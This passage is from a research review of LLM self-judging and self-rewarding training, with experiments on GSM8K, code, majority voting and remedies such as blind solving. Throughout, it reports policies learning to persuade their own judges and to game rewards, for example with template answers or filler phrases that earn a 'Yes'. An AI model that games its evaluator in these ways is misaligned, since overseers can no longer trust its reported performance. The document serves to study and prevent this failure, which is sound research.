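Zhou tested these claims on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them. Zhou then used DPO to train it on pairs of answers to the same question, one accepted and one rejected. After two rounds, Zhou used a hidden check to compare the model's answers on 1,319 other questions with the answer key. Zhou ran the experiment with three random seeds.

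Zhou made the policy answer without working the problem out first by switching off its reasoning mode and requiring it to give the final answer before a short explanation. Zhou did this to keep accuracy low, which gave the judge many wrong answers that it could misjudge.

The pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed flat, at 20.9% before training and 20.2% after. The final gap between the two was 73.5 points, close to the ceiling of 79.1. The judge was already badly wrong about this policy before training, when the gap was about 51 points, and self-play added about 23.

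In self-play the judge could become more lenient as the network changes, so Zhou also froze the original judge and had it score answers from before and after the first round. On a subset of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before the round and 89% after. The rate rose from 44% to 93% with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% with a 14-billion-parameter one. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the answers had become more convincing. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty. Judges from other model families also accepted them more often. After five rounds of training, the pass rate was still near 90% and accuracy showed no statistically significant change.

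In a control, Zhou kept the algorithm and data but chose the preferred answers by exact match with the answer key. The judge–truth gap moved by less than a point, so DPO alone does not cause the inflation. But accuracy rose by only about three points even with correct labels, so the policy's flat accuracy under the judge's labels is weak evidence that those labels contained nothing useful to learn.

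An independent experiment on GSM8K supports that reading. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and let it write out its solutions. After each solution, they asked the same network "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward in a variant of GRPO. This judge also saw the candidate and had no answer key, yet accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the key. A judge that candidates can persuade may still score correct answers higher often enough to provide a useful reward for a while.

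### Settings with high accuracy

The gap shrinks when the policy makes fewer errors. Zhou compares four settings, with the ceiling computed from the accuracy before training:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap | Wrong answers accepted after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
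| Qwen3-4B, written reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89% | 11 points | −4 points | not reported |

The third row comes from a single run on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. The judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the gap was small mainly because few answers were wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones. When most answers are right, a judge has less room to overstate the pass rate, even if it is just as easy to persuade.

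A harder benchmark does not necessarily produce a larger gap. On the two hardest levels of a competition mathematics set, Qwen3-4B with written reasoning was right 64% of the time, and the gap was about nine points before any training. The judge's strictness also matters. When Llama-3.1-8B played both roles on GSM8K, it initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and self-play inflated its verdicts less.

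Two rounds of DPO cannot show whether high accuracy gives lasting protection. Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had passed 90%. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the policy learned to get "Yes" for wrong answers by using formulaic reasoning and repeating its final answer. At peak accuracy, fewer than 10% of answers were wrong, so accepting all of them would have raised the reward less than ten points above accuracy. That limit no longer held once wrong answers became more common. Showing the judge the true answer for 1% of the training questions largely prevented the collapse.

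### Code and a second policy

Best-of-n selection produces a similar gap without training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and then act as judge to pick among them. Hidden unit tests measured whether the programs worked. The judge–truth gap was 20 points with one program per problem and 59 points with 16 to choose from, although the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The policy wrote its reasoning normally in this experiment, so the effect does not depend on the artificial restriction used for GSM8K. Ministral-3-8B, choosing among 16 of its own answers to each of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a gap of 35 points, but the checking program could not read nearly a third of its final answers.

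The wording of the judge's instructions could reverse the sign of the gap. When Llama-3.1-8B chose among the same programs, the gap was −11 points under a strict instruction and +72 under a lenient one. Zhou takes this as evidence that the verdict depends on the prompt rather than the program's correctness. But this is an extreme case, because the judge could hardly tell working programs from broken ones under either instruction.

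Zhou also repeated the GSM8K self-play with Google's Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge. In three of five runs, each with a different seed, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy did not change significantly, and the gap between the two grew from 41 points to between 56 and 63. In the other two runs, the pass rate fell slightly and the judge did not accept more of the wrong answers. All five runs began from the same model and judge, so the blind spot did not guarantee that the policy would learn to exploit it. The Gemma runs in which the pass rate rose produced longer answers, many of which hit the length limit, whereas the accepted errors in the Qwen runs had become shorter.

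### Having the judge answer first

Telling the judge to be careful did little. Zhou instructed it to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the candidate when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

In commit-first judging, the candidate answer stays in the prompt, but the judge must first write "My answer:" followed by its own answer, and it accepts the candidate only if the two match. With this procedure, the same Qwen3-4B judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, or about one answer on a subset of 128 questions. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time. A Llama-3.1-8B judge accepted 3.5% of wrong answers under the same rule.

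In *blind solving*, the judge answers the question without seeing the candidate answer, and a program then compares the two. On the full set of 1,319 questions, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before self-play and 1.0% after, along with 97% of the correct ones. Training had made the candidate answers more convincing, but the judge answered each question without seeing them.

The effect is large, but the comparison changes more than the order of the steps. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its format put the score before the explanation, so it probably scored most candidates before working anything out. Qwen3-4B is right only 21% of the time when it must answer immediately. It committed to the right answer 97% of the time, so it must have worked through the problems first. Some of the improvement therefore comes from giving the judge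 room to reason. The small GPT-4 test partly separates these effects. Of the 11 failures that Zheng and colleagues eliminated, eight disappeared when GPT-4 solved the problem with the answers in view, and three more when it solved the problem separately.

#### The independence bound

A judge that accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong candidate only if it gives the same wrong answer itself. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions:

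$$f\le 1-s$$

Here s is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy gets wrong. Zhou puts it at about 93%, which limits f to about 7%. For the ordinary judge, f can rise toward 100% whatever the judge knows, because its verdict doesn't have to depend on an answer of its own.

Zhou calls persuasion "anchoring" and also uses the bound to detect it. The judge told to solve each problem first had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, about 65 points above the ceiling. If it did solve each problem and compare the results, the candidate answer must have changed the judge's own solution. By a standard inequality, that solution must then carry at least 2Δ² nats of information about the candidate, where Δ is the excess over the ceiling. With Δ = 0.649, this is 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits. The calculation assumes that the judge followed the instruction. A judge that approved answers without solving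 the problems would also exceed the ceiling, and its verdicts would be just as unreliable.

#### Blind solving as the reward

Zhou then repeated the self-play with blind solving as the reward. Across three seeds and two rounds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With the ordinary judge, the false-positive rate on the same subset of questions had risen from 65% to 89%. Accuracy stayed about the same under both rewards, so blind solving prevented the inflation but did not improve the policy.

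The Gemma version of this test is harder to interpret. None of Zhou's three seeds inflated with blind solving, but one had not inflated with the ordinary judge either. The judge also changed from Gemma to Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, so the procedure was not the only difference. A cleaner comparison uses the same judge on the same answers. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong final answers from the two inflated runs when it scored them directly, and 0.5% and 1% when it solved the problems blind.

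#### Judges that cannot solve the task

Committing to an answer helps only a judge whose answers are mostly right. In the code experiment, Zhou had the judge sketch its own algorithm before scoring. The best-of-16 gap fell from 38 to 23 points with Qwen3-8B as the judge, but rose from 59 to 64 with Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Asking for a complete program instead of a sketch gave nearly the same result. A 14-billion-parameter judge did about as well as Qwen3-8B, so a substantial gap remained even with the better solvers.

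Lin and colleagues found a similar threshold when they gave each judge its own answer as a reference. On MMLU-Pro, this improved verdicts only for judges that could answer more than about half the questions, and the researchers expect the threshold to differ between datasets. A judge with a wrong reference can also reject a correct answer. This complicates training on questions near the limit of a model's ability, where the policy makes many errors and a judge of similar ability often cannot find the right answer either.

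### When the judge makes the same mistake

Blind solving stops the candidate from influencing the judge, but it does not remove shared errors. The false-positive rate of a blind-solving judge is a product of two factors:

$$f=(1-s)\times m$$

where m is the chance that the judge's wrong answer is the same as the policy's. In Zhou's GSM8K experiment, 1 − s was about 7% and f about 1.2%, so m was roughly one in six.

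Both factors were low under conditions that favored the method. The judge could reason and the policy could not, so the same network was right 93% of the time as judge and 21% as policy. Many of the policy's errors were probably slips from answering too quickly, which the judge was not especially likely to repeat. In ordinary training the policy reasons too, so the errors that remain are ones that careful reasoning did not prevent, and the same network is likely to make many of them again as judge.

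Suppose a policy that reasons answers 40% of a set of hard questions correctly. An identical network judges it by blind solving and is also right 40% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time on the questions that the policy gets wrong. If half of the judge's wrong answers on those questions match the policy's, it accepts 40% of the policy's errors. An unrelated judge with the same overall accuracy might get 35% of those questions right and match the policy's answer on 15% of the ones it misses, so it would accept about 10% of the errors. The bound holds for both judges if s is measured on the questions that the policy gets wrong, but a developer who measures only overall accuracy would see no difference between them. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would loosen the bound, and the GSM8K experiment gives little idea of how much.

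Results from multiple-choice tests suggest that m can be high. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. The models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give about 13%, and 60% on another, where chance would give 33%. Like Goel and colleagues, they found more overlap between accurate models, and also between models from the same company. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple choice offers only a few ways to be wrong, so wrong numerical answers to free-form questions should match less often.

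Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This is blind solving, since the judge never sees a candidate answer and so can't be persuaded by one. Judges still overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, because a shared wrong answer counted as correct. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, which were right on questions that the judge got wrong.

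Shared origin also seems to matter when the judge sees the candidate answer and can reason before ruling on it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judging on nine benchmarks, with models writing out their reasoning first. Among 21 post-trained models, better problem solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. A judge that is merely persuadable should not be so selective about whose errors it accepts. As a model improves, the errors it still makes are increasingly those it cannot detect. But these judges did not have to commit to an answer of their own first, so the results do not show how much of the effect that step would remove.

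#### Training toward the judge's own answer

Using a blind-solving judge as the reward amounts to grading the policy against an answer key that the judge wrote. The expected reward for an answer is the probability that the judge gives the same answer, so the policy maximizes its expected reward by giving the judge's most common answer to each question, even when that answer is wrong.

If the judge is the current policy, the policy is rewarded for agreeing with itself. A closely related method, majority voting, samples many answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that such a reward drives the policy toward the answer that was most likely at the start, even if that answer is wrong.

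The method can look accurate at first because wrong answers differ from one another. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes training that began with 37% of the majority answers correct but 92% of the rewards correct, since most wrong answers did not match the wrong majority. A low m provides this benefit, but training can remove it by making the answers more alike. In another run that the review covers, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

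*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme example in which Qwen2.5-3B, trained by majority vote on science questions, learned to give 0 as its final answer to every problem. It earned the full reward because all its samples agreed. In two of these cases, its written reasoning contained the correct answer. A fixed blind-solving judge would reject the zeros, but it would still reward errors that it consistently makes itself.

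### Answers that cannot be matched

Blind solving suits GSM8K because each answer is a single number, whereas essays and advice have no single answer to match. For these, Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or an executable test, but leaves this to future work. The closest Zhou comes to testing this is the code experiment, in which the judge compared candidates with its own solution. The gap narrowed in that experiment but did not close.

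Giving the judge one good answer for comparison can even make its judgments worse. Kumar and colleagues asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Showing judges the original article improved their precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. On essays, however, a judge that first writes its own might mark down a good candidate for being different.

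Zhou's policies all had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and the training experiments used mainly grade-school arithmetic. Much larger models can solve these problems easily, so a blind-solving judge would have little trouble with them. The larger models make their errors on harder problems, where the judge's answer is less reliable and there may be no answer key for measuring s.

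## The view that a model can train on its own verdicts within limits

In the puzzle game Countdown, players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Finding (7 × 3) − 2 for a target of 19 can take many attempts, but checking it takes two operations. The case for self-judging is based on tasks like this one. A model that recognizes right answers more reliably than it produces them can train on the answers it accepts and become more accurate without outside labels. This can work, at least for a while, even if the judge makes mistakes.

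### The gap between producing and checking

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity, the *generation–verification gap*:

$$\text{gap}=J(\pi_g)-J(\pi)$$

Here J is average accuracy, π is the policy, and π_g is the policy after judge g has reweighted its answers, for example by discarding those it rejects. When the same model is both policy and judge, the gap is how much one round of self-training can improve accuracy. This gap is separate from the judge–truth gap, and a judge can have both at once.

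If the policy has accuracy a and the judge has false-positive rate f and false-negative rate n, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{a(1-n)}{a(1-n)+(1-a)f}$$

The answers a judge accepts are correct more often than the policy's answers overall whenever the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Even the judge in Zhou's GSM8K experiment did so before training. Of the answers it accepted, 28% were correct, compared with 21% of all answers. But the gain shrinks as training raises the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers.

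Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers per question. The weakest models, including Llama-2 7B, had no positive gap with almost any judging method, although they could solve some of the problems. With some methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. Most models gained nothing on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. When the researchers repeated the cycle, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, at the same rate regardless of model size, and the answers became less diverse.

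### Sharpening what the model already half knows

Self-training adds no outside information, so any gain has to come from something already in the model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the gain in computational terms. A language model can easily compute the probability it assigns to a given answer, but finding its most probable answer is much harder, because it writes one word at a time and the number of possible answers is enormous. The paper calls any process that moves probability toward answers the model itself scores highly *sharpening*.

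In their simplest version, the score is the log-probability of the answer under the starting model. With that as the only reward, the KL-penalized objective has the solution

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

This is the earlier formula for a judge that scores familiar text higher, without the rest of the reward. It therefore improves accuracy when the model's more probable answers are also its better ones, as they often are. Across seven models and six tasks, selecting the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat the usual shortcut of taking the most probable word at each step. The idealized training loop in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) recomputes the score from the current model every round. At β = 1, each round squares the probabilities, so after three rounds an answer that was twice as common as another is 256 times as common.

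#### A majority that is right and a majority that is wrong

Majority voting, which gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the policy's most common one, is a simple form of sharpening. According to He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, if the majority answer has probability p, the optimal policy after one round gives it probability

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

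Suppose that on 70% of the questions, the policy gives the right answer half the time and splits the rest between two wrong answers. On the other 30%, it gives one wrong answer half the time, the right answer 30% of the time and another wrong answer 20% of the time. Suppose also that training uses β = 0.5 and resets the reference model after each round.

| Round | Correct where the majority is right | Correct where the majority is wrong | Overall accuracy | Average reward |
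|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 50% | 30% | 44% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 7% | 64% | 88% |
| 2 | 98% | 1% | 69% | 98% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 70% | 99.8% |

Accuracy rises by 26 points, to 70%, without any labels. It stops there because the untrained model's majority answer was right on 70% of the questions, so a user could have had the same accuracy by taking a majority vote of that model's answers. On the remaining questions, the policy used to give the right answer 30% of the time. An answer key would have reinforced those right answers, but this training almost eliminated them. If the starting majority had been right on only 30% of the questions, accuracy would have fallen from 36% to 30%, and the reward would have risen exactly as before.

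He et al. looked for this pattern by training a small Qwen3 model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident answers. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. On two problems the answer changed from wrong to right, and on one it changed from right to wrong. Sharpening on a problem the model got wrong could still improve its results on other problems, which the formula does not predict because it treats every question separately.

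### Gains from self-judging

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), at Meta and New York University, made the method widely known with *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four answers to a new prompt and scored each out of five, averaging three attempts. They then used DPO to train it on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scored answers. The new model served as both policy and judge in the next round.

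Two such rounds raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the gold judge, from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. The model also became a slightly better judge, as its agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. Most of its skill at judging came from people, however, since the human-ranked grading examples had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may explain part of the higher win rate, since the average length more than doubled. They also preferred the later models' answers in blind comparisons on 50 prompts, which is some reassurance. Mathematics improved little, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues left open whether longer training would lead to reward hacking. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tried to extend the method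 to mathematics by having the model judge individual steps.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (also titled *RLSR: Reinforcement Learning from Self Reward*), Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested self-judging on tasks that a program can check, so they could compare it with true rewards. A Qwen 2.5 7B policy learned Countdown with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, which saw only the final answer and not the reasoning. They tried four prompts for the judge, and the policy learned to exploit three of them. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did with a formal checker. But they had revised the prompts to reduce false positives, and counting those requires a formal checker, so the judge's prompt included some information from outside the model.

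In a second experiment, the same model wrote its own practice integrals, solved them and judged the solutions. It reached 43% on the MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam, an 8% improvement over the base model, and then plateaued. Simonds and colleagues suspect that the frozen judge was preventing further improvement. GPT-4o scored 42%, but a difference this small means little on a 20-problem exam. On simpler integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, but the policy still improved.

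A policy can also learn from a judge that is worse than it is at the task. With GPT-4o as the judge, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning rose from 50% to 67% on the exam, far above GPT-4o's score. It was still improving when Simonds and colleagues stopped training because of the cost.

He and colleagues got a similar result on Countdown with newer models, the Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The accuracy of the judge's rewards fell about 200 steps into training, as the policy tried to exploit the judge, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. The policy's true accuracy kept rising. Rewarding confidence instead worked much worse. Checking a Countdown answer takes only a short calculation, so both Countdown results come from close to the best case for self-judging.

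### From sharpening to collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that accuracy can collapse in real training, whereas it levels off in the majority-vote example. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched the majority of 32 samples, and measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems that were not in the training data. With two of the three training sets, the policy essentially matched the best accuracy of one trained on true labels. At its peak, it was about twice as accurate as the starting model.

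The third training set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. At first, accuracy on the test problems rose about as fast as it did with true labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, and the reward and the KL divergence jumped at the same point. The policy had learned to write a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question, much like the model that answered 0 to every science problem. Training on one of the easier sets also collapsed when it went beyond two passes through the data.

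One network answers all the questions, so a single rule, "always give this answer", can earn the reward on all of them. Once the policy begins to follow that rule, the majority answer changes, and the reward changes with it. Sharpening alone does not explain this, because if the policy sharpened its answers to each question separately, it would keep giving different answers to different questions, and its accuracy would settle at the level of the starting majority.

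The remedies that work support this explanation. Shafayat and colleagues computed majority answers once, from the untrained model, and used them as a fixed answer key. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. A template answer earns little reward under this method because the correct answers in the key differ from question to question. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also made it harder for the model to settle on a template answer. One version compares answers across reworded forms of a question, and another takes its labels from a copy of the model that changes slowly. They report stable training and, in several cases, accuracy that matched or exceeded that of training with true labels.

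Freezing a judge that reads the candidate answer offers less protection than using stored labels, which stay the same whatever the policy writes. The policy can still find a new kind of answer that the frozen judge wrongly accepts. Rentschler and Roberts, whose reward came from a judge's "Yes", found little difference in accuracy whether the judge was a frozen copy of the model or changed with the policy. Accuracy also peaked and then declined under frozen judges from two other model families.

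The form of the collapse depends on the reward. He and colleagues report that rewarding an answer's raw probability tends to produce very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty often produces repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. They compared five such rewards and varied four training settings, and nearly every run eventually got worse.

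### The self-confirming loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, trace these failures to reward errors that grow with the policy's confidence. They use three measures. For each answer i, let r_i be the reward it received, r*_i the reward it deserved, and r̃_i the reward it would get from the policy's own votes alone.

- *Reward noise* is the average of |r_i − r*_i|, so it measures how wrong the rewards are.
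- *Self-feedback bias* is 1 minus the average of |r_i − r̃_i|. It equals 1 when the policy's own votes fully determine the reward.
- *Symmetry bias* compares the two directions of error. It is U/O − p/(1 − p), where U is the average under-reward, O is the average over-reward and p is accuracy. If errors struck right and wrong answers equally often, U/O would equal p/(1 − p), so a negative value means that the rewards err on the generous side.

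In the majority-vote example, all the errors before training come from the 30% of questions with a wrong majority. On those questions, half of the answers are wrong but rewarded, and 30% are right but unrewarded. Pooled over all questions, the noise is 0.24 and the symmetry bias is about −0.2. After two rounds of training, the noise has risen only to 0.30, but the symmetry bias is about −2.2, because nearly all the remaining errors are rewards for wrong answers. The self-feedback bias is 1 throughout.

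Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on synthetic arithmetic and added two kinds of error to the true rewards, rewarding some wrong answers and failing to reward some right ones. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm. Tying the reward to the policy's own predictions helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

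They remedy this by having several policies vote together. By default they train two, each on a different part of the questions, and pool their answers. When the answers agree strongly, an answer's reward depends mostly on whether it matches the majority. When agreement is weak, the reward is closer to the answer's share of the votes, so a plausible minority answer still gets some reward. Training also uses fewer of the majority's answers when confidence is low. At the end, the method merges the policies' weights into one model.

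The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on DAPO, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the share of problems the model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight right |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| the model as its own judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| majority vote of one policy | 33.0% | 47.1% |
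| pooled vote of two policies | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| true labels | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The pooled vote came close to true labels in average accuracy. The last column fits with sharpening, since both voting methods made the policy right more often while slightly reducing the share of problems it could solve at all. Even true labels barely raised that share. The model that judged its own answers did much worse than both voting methods and ended well below its starting accuracy.

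*Co-RL* (2026) also found that prolonged majority-vote training collapses, and it likewise proposes training a diverse group of models together. However, adding judges does not always help. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four models, three of them from other families, and the policy still learned to write wrong solutions that most of the judges accepted. Their judges read the candidate solution before judging it, whereas in Tan and colleagues' method each policy answers the question itself, as in blind solving.

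### Whether the reward or the tasks cause the collapse

Tan and colleagues treat collapse as a problem of reward design. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that when a model also writes its own tasks, which tasks enter training matters more than how the reward is designed.

In their experiments, one Qwen3-4B model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program with an input, and as solver, it predicts the output. The solver is rewarded either for matching the program's true output or according to the share of its 16 attempts that agree with each other. A gate admits a task only if the program runs and prints the same output twice. The researchers also built a second version of the task in a tiny arithmetic language that the model could not have seen in pretraining. Every valid program in that language has exactly one answer.

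| Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the twin task |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| true output | on | 71% | 61% |
| agreement | on | 67% | 60–63% |
| true output | off | under 1% | 50–58% |
| agreement | off | under 1% | 18–38% |

On Python, the result depended on the gate. Without it, the training pool filled with programs whose output varied from run to run or depended on how Python displays a number. The solver then learned nothing useful, even from a true reward. When the reward was agreement, the solver learned to agree with itself regardless of the answer, and after about 200 steps its reward was near the maximum while its accuracy was near zero.

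Giving the proposer access to the true outputs made this second failure happen faster, which Pu and colleagues call the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner tasks, on which the solver's attempts agree more easily. With the gate on, the same proposer did no harm.

When the gate let through just 5% of the invalid tasks, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks grew from 16 to 44 points, but validation accuracy hardly changed. Validation accuracy was still 65% when the gate let through 20% of the invalid tasks, but only 0.4% at 40%. The average over several types of task still looked normal at 40%, so a broad benchmark would not have revealed the failure.

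Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. Their own twin task is evidence against the second claim. With the gate off, the solver trained on true outputs stayed near its starting accuracy, while the one trained on agreement fell far below it. Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself acts as a gate because its programs are never ambiguous. But both solvers used the same language, so the difference between them must come from the reward.

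The first claim also looks too broad. DAPO and GSM8K consist of problems with definite answers, the kind such a gate is meant to select, yet policies trained on both have collapsed. Pu and colleagues' runs lasted at most 700 steps, so they don't rule out a later collapse with the gate on. The two explanations seem to cover different failures. Ambiguous tasks can ruin training under any reward, and rewarding agreement can ruin it even on unambiguous ones.

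### Conditions under which self-judging has held up

#### The length of training and the number of problems

Self-judging has worked best in short runs. In He and colleagues' experiments with rewards based on confidence or agreement, even the most stable settings collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. Surprisingly, over 600 steps with majority-vote rewards, a policy trained on only 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while one trained on 512 or more collapsed. With few problems, the network can apparently memorize an answer to each, which changes it less than learning a general rule such as the template. Training on 32 problems moved the policy about half as far from its starting point, in KL divergence, as training on 512. Majority-vote training is therefore fairly safe for adapting a model to a small set of questions, but Shafayat and colleagues saw only modest gains there over voting with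 the untrained model.

How fast the judge changes may also matter. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, built a toy system with only 4,096 possible outputs, so the policy's true quality is known exactly. When the judge trained on the policy's outputs after every policy update, quality stalled at 1.59 on the toy's scale. Updating the judge a tenth as often raised it to 1.91, while freezing the judge gave 1.61. Averaging several judges improved the worst runs but not the best ones. The toy involves no language, so it can suggest a mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real model.

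#### The starting model

A policy trained on its own verdicts takes longer to collapse if its confident answers are usually right. He and colleagues trained seven base models by majority vote and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate. OLMo-2-7B reached that point after 34 steps, Llama-3.1-8B after 40 and Qwen3-8B-Base after 383. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on true labels, so He and colleagues propose the collapse step as a test of whether a base model is worth training, since it takes little compute to measure. Easier questions have a similar effect. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the policy kept improving through three passes and came close to the accuracy it reached with true labels on the full set. They could identify the easy questions without labels by measuring how often the model's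 answers agreed.

Many of the best results come from Qwen models, which makes those results harder to interpret. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, warns that some gains from rewarding confidence may reflect test problems that leaked into the training data. A model that has memorized an answer would tend to be both confident and right about it, and sharpening would bring the answer out. Such gains would not carry over to new problems.

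#### The amount of outside truth

Nearly all the successful runs used some outside check on correctness, even when the reward did not. Pu and colleagues' gate ran every program, and Simonds and colleagues tuned their judge's prompt on a task with a checker. A developer can also use a few labels to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at the same step.

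Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answers to a fraction of the prompts during training. Without these answers, the policy had gotten a "Yes" from the judge with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". With true answers on 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

It is surprising that 1% is enough, since the policy can still fool the judge on the other 99%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers keep the judge's standard of correctness from drifting. The logarithmic reward may also help. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% gains about 0.1, while lowering it from 90% to 0.1% loses 6.8, so one exposed trick can cancel the gains from about 70 successful ones of that size. If this explains why 1% is enough, a judge that gives only a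 pass or fail would need a larger share of known answers.

A few labels do not always prevent reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes training small models on a mix of labeled and unlabeled problems, with a larger model judging their code. Reward hacking occasionally persisted on the unlabeled problems even when the labeled ones gave a reasonable signal. When training without any labels, the researchers told the models to write out their full reasoning and gave no reward to programs of fewer than four lines. These fixes made some runs more stable, but in others every answer scored zero and training collapsed.

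## Does a judge from another model family catch the errors?

Zhou tested whether a judge's mistakes come from sharing an origin with the policy or from being shown a persuasive answer. Four other models, which had taken no part in the training, scored the wrong answers from the GSM8K self-play, in which Qwen3-4B was both policy and judge. If shared origin causes the mistakes, a judge from another model family should reject many of the wrong answers that the policy's own judge accepts. If persuasive answers cause them, the outside judge should accept those answers too, and accept more of them as training goes on.

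### Re-scoring the wrong answers

A judge that already accepts 76% of wrong answers has less room to get worse, so the last column divides each rise by the share of wrong answers the judge rejected before self-play.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play | Rise in points | Share of headroom used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 | 73% |
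| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 | 65% |

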